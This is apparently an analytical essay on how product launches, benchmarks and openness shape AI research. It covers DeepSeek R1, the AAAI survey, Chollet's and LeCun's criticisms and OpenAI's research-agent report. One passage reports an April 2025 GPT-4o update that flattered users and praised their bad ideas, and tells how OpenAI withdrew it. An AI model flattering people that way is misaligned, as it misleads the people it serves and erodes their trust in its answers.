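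Careful documentation gets less attention than a model launch. Weixin Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards, the pages on Hugging Face where developers describe their models. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but often left out the model's limitations and how they had evaluated it. The team then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads rose somewhat afterwards, so documentation may benefit developers more than they think.

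Open-source maintenance pays badly. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that works with open-source programmers, 60% of maintainers said they were not paid for it. Even generous companies seldom release failed experiments, because these give developers nothing to download.

### When others can repeat the work

DeepSeek's R1, which made public much of what OpenAI had hidden, is the best argument for open release. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the model's weights and a paper describing the training method and two approaches that hadn't worked. The company got enormous attention. Its app reached the top of Apple's download chart, and NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors thought good models might need fewer chips.

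The method, a form of reinforcement learning, is simple enough to describe. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. An answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones.

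In September 2025 Nature published a revised account of R1, which it described as the first major language model to go through peer review. Eight experts reviewed the work, and at their request DeepSeek added technical details, such as the kinds of data it had used, and toned down language that made the model sound human. According to the paper, turning DeepSeek's existing base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. R1 had already been famous for eight months, so DeepSeek had little publicity to gain from the extra work, and few companies have followed its example.

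Other researchers began repeating the method within days, often on smaller open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little or nothing for models from other families. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do.

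One possibility was that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. When another team gave a Qwen model the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time, but it never did so for problems published after its release. This is strong evidence that the older problems were in its training data, though outsiders can't check because Alibaba hasn't released the data.

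Outsiders can examine the training of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The institute releases the training text, code and training records, along with the final weights and copies of the model from many stages of training. Its researchers removed test questions from the data for OLMo 3, released in November 2025, and then tried training the model with random rewards. The model's scores didn't improve, as expected if it hadn't memorised the answers.

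With an open-weight model, other people can repeat a test, adapt the model and examine its internal activity. With a fully open model, they can also remove some of the training data, retrain the model and see what changes. Full openness is much more useful for finding out why a model works, but fully open models are weaker. OLMo has never competed with the best closed models, and it has far fewer users than Qwen. It depends on people who will pay for openness itself. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million, about half from each, to the Allen Institute for AI's work on open models for science, which is less than the four big companies plan to spend every two hours in 2026.

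The ARC Prize contest rewards openness by paying contestants only if they publish their solutions. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish and gave up the prize. The money went to a team that had scored 53.5% and published its method. The following year ARC Prize required contestants to publish before they could learn their official scores. MindsAI entered again, published its method and came third.

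## What AI researchers report about the effect on their work

Publication counts and budgets show what researchers produced and who paid for it, but not what they would rather have been doing. Surveys can show how common a complaint is, at least among respondents, while interviews can show how pressure works inside one laboratory but not whether it works the same way in others.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

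The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Twenty-four experienced researchers wrote its 17 chapters, and AAAI staff sent out a questionnaire on the same topics, which drew 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Most of the field evidently didn't answer, since AAAI's conference that year received nearly 13,000 papers. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly at universities and 19%, about 90 people, in corporate research. More than half were in North America.

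Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in a physical environment). Of the embodied AI group, 74% said the topic was relevant to their own research, and the panel warned readers about this selection bias.

Journalists most often quoted the finding, reported by The Decoder, that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as scaling up.

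Models have improved enormously since March 2025. They have proved famous theorems, and by November 2026 ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores of 97% to 100% on its unfamiliar games. Respondents who expected language models to stall soon were wrong, but those who meant that more data and chips wouldn't be enough may still be right, because companies also improved their methods a great deal, above all by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

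Of the people who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and symbols, as early AI programs did. GPT-6 Astra is a language model, but ARC Prize found that it turned each game into compact logical rules and invented its own algebraic shorthand to plan its moves. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic models for nearly a decade, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". People who expected language models to learn such things without a separate symbolic program could also claim the finding supports their view.

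In the chapter on perception and reality, which Gizmodo covered, 79% of those who answered disagreed that the public perception of AI's capabilities matches the reality. Asked how the mismatch hinders research, 74% chose the answer that hype drives the directions of research, and another 12% chose the answer that theoretical research suffers.

That 74% is the survey's best evidence for the critics, but it is weak. The question was worded as if the mismatch does hinder research, and only about a third of the respondents took this part of the survey. People who are annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose it. Respondents also gave an opinion about the whole field, which they could hold even if hype had not affected their own research.

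The survey shows that many academic researchers don't have AGI as their main aim. According to van der Weij's summary of the report on the forum LessWrong, 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. About 58% of respondents were concerned about a lack of resources for ethics research, according to the chapter on ethics and safety. One complained that students graduate and do "exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

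Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who helped write the report, gave a more direct version of the critics' point than appears in any of the survey questions. Speaking for himself rather than reporting a survey result, he complained to New Scientist, in remarks quoted by TechSpot, that companies had invested vast sums in scaling without any comparable effort to understand what was going on.

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which helps American computer scientists set research priorities, also held roundtables with AI researchers in early 2025. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) presents its authors' ideas, which the discussions influenced, rather than the participants' own, so it doesn't show how many participants held each view.

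### Chollet's five to ten years

François Chollet made the best-known accusation that effort had been diverted from AGI research. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had "set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", probably five to ten. He argued that it had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and had started a wave of hype in which language models "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He considered language models an off-ramp on the way to AGI, and so thought the money and people devoted to them were mostly misdirected.

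He also said that progress had been faster around 2015, when perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked in AI, because researchers explored more directions. He said that big laboratories had tried his ARC puzzles, done badly and published nothing. If so, other researchers missed some useful negative results.

The complaint about secrecy is well supported, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both publish less about their best models than they used to. It is harder to say how much this slowed anyone down. OpenAI's Astra reached 99.9% on ARC Prize's games on 3 September 2026, and a Google model reached 97.46% less than six weeks later, on 13 October. Models that DeepSeek and Meta released that October scored under 6%. Secrecy may do the most harm to developers outside the three leading companies, or the DeepSeek and Meta models may have used much less computing power.

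The complaint about language models depends on whether they really were an off-ramp. In the same interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, said his more optimistic friends thought developers could supply the missing ability within a couple of years by rewarding a language model for chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer, which they saw as a fairly straightforward addition. Chollet replied that it was an empirical question, but his intuition was that this was the hard part.

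Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on Chollet's puzzles, and Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). A month after that, DeepSeek published the method behind R1, which had learned to reason very much as Patel's friends had described.

Chollet continued to criticise scaling in 2025. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that the focus on ever-larger models had blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, had "plateaued on true generalization". In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) still described leading models' reasoning as limited by what their training had covered.

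Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that, after Astra came out, Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, also admitted that it had expected models to need far more moves than people to learn a new game. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels when run in the harness that preserves its reasoning.

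Chollet could accept all this and still think OpenAI caused a delay, because progress can be faster than he expected but still slower than it could have been. But a delay of five to ten years now looks implausible. If AGI arrives in 2030, that would mean it would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI. The estimate made more sense when he thought AGI was much further off. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted the remark this October, a month after the new forecast, so people may take it for his current view.

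In 2019, well before ChatGPT, Chollet complained to The Verge that press coverage was driving milestones in video games, and that researchers would be doing something else if the public weren't interested. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, which beat the world champions that year, is the obvious example. OpenAI trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant. But it had published PPO in 2017, before those matches. The matches showed that PPO worked at a much larger scale, which was useful to know, though a less expensive experiment might have shown it too.

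### Reasons for leaving

Yann LeCun's account of Meta is more specific because he worked there for twelve years. In January 2026, two months after announcing he would leave, he told the Financial Times that Meta's leaders had pressed the team building its language models to move faster. He said that his own laboratory had newer ideas to offer, but that the team chose safe, proven methods. He also said the team had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results.

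This is the sort of diversion that critics describe, and LeCun was in a position to see it. But he was also raising money for AMI Labs, whose purpose is to pursue an alternative to language models, and he had led the research that Meta passed over. Meta's managers might say that Llama 4 was already late and that his ideas weren't ready.

Jerry Tworek, who had led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company the same month. He said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. In February the Financial Times reported that other senior staff had left because OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of longer-term research. Mark Chen, by then OpenAI's head of research, denied this and said that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

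Chen and Tworek could both be right. A company can spend most of its computing on research and still have no room for a particular kind. If 300 projects all try to improve one family of language models, Chen can truthfully say that the company does a lot of research, but someone who wants to study a different design will find its range of research narrow.

### What people inside the laboratories can point to

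People who defend building products usually start with the money it brings in. OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion covered at most about half of its spending on computing, and investors had to pay for the rest. But they probably would not have invested as much if nobody had been using ChatGPT.

Products also bring in users, who find faults that a laboratory's own tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and people soon noticed that the model was flattering them and praising their bad ideas. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and began to develop tests for flattery. Without the launch, the company might have taken much longer to discover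 the problem. However, OpenAI thought the flattery came partly from training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, provides the most detailed evidence from inside a laboratory, with figures on the use of AI agents for research work. The figures cover the company's whole research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the available computing power had also grown.

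The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. They did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the questions and judged the results. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Between January and July, the agents' success rates generally rose on tasks at several levels of difficulty. Several teams had been holding office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Fewer people came this year, and one team ended its office hours.

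If an agent can set up an ablation overnight, researchers have less reason to skip it, which could help them a lot in explaining their results. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the additional experiments tested an explanation and how many were only meant to improve a score.

The September report is also a milestone. OpenAI had promised an "automated research intern" by that month and used its own measurements to decide that it had kept the promise. An AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

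On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, which gives some evidence of what researchers do when they can't pursue their favourite project. Over the next week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing and that the total fell by only about 2%. As far as the report shows, researchers quickly moved to other models, and nothing suggests that they used the time to study why existing models work. However, the figures cover only one week under emergency rules, so they are a poor guide to what researchers would do over a year.

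### Who speaks, and why

Researchers who leave a company are more likely to have been unhappy there than those who stay. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 researchers, 300 feel pressed to produce visible results. In a year, 20% of those 300 leave, compared with 5% of the other 700, so 60 of the 95 who leave felt the pressure. A journalist who interviews everyone who left will therefore find that 63% felt it, while the figure among those who stayed is 27%. The true figure for the whole laboratory is 30%, so interviewing the people who stayed would give a more accurate estimate, provided they felt free to speak openly.

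AI researchers may not report how demonstration-driven milestones affect their work, because their pay often includes shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. These agreements may have prevented some complaints before that date.

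Academics have interests too. A professor who can't afford to train a large model would benefit if other researchers believed that large models are the wrong approach.

OpenAI gains from speed, so calls for a slowdown from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are especially convincing. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when the September figures appeared, Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Kahn (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, that he had a proposal for coordinating a slowdown by late November. He was worried about danger rather than poor science, but his statements show that at least one senior person who stayed doesn't simply repeat what suits the business.

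Pieraccini, who admits that he made some of the unkept promises about speech recognition, now complains that companies build systems out of many cooperating agents and that few people ask whether they need more than one. On a travel-booking task, he found that a single agent did as well as several with the same amount of computing. He tested only that task and hasn't yet published the details, but once he does, other people can repeat the experiment.

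### What a good survey would ask

If milestones divert research, researchers should be able to name projects they dropped. A useful survey would ask about specific events rather than the field in general. It would ask researchers whether, in the past twelve months, they had stopped or postponed a project because its results would be hard to show to other people, and if so, what the project was and what they did instead. It would also ask whether anyone had denied them computing resources for an experiment meant to explain a result, or stopped them from publishing one. It should ask just as directly whether a successful launch or record had funded work they couldn't otherwise have done, so that it collects evidence for both sides.

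The survey's organizers should draw names at random from lists of conference authors and company staff, include people who have recently left, and publish the response rate. University researchers could run it, since staff may not trust their employer's promise of anonymity. With 400 replies from a random sample, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Comparing companies with universities would take about 400 replies from each, and the margin on the difference would be about 7 points. Some companies will probably not share their staff lists, so the organizers might have to start with researchers who have published papers and miss the people whose work is most secret.

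Anyone surveying AI researchers about this should also ask the same people again a year later. If a researcher says in 2027 that she plans to find out why her model fails, and in 2028 that she spent the year on a product launch, her answers are much better evidence than a former employee's memory of a lost project. She may also report that the launch led her to a better research question.
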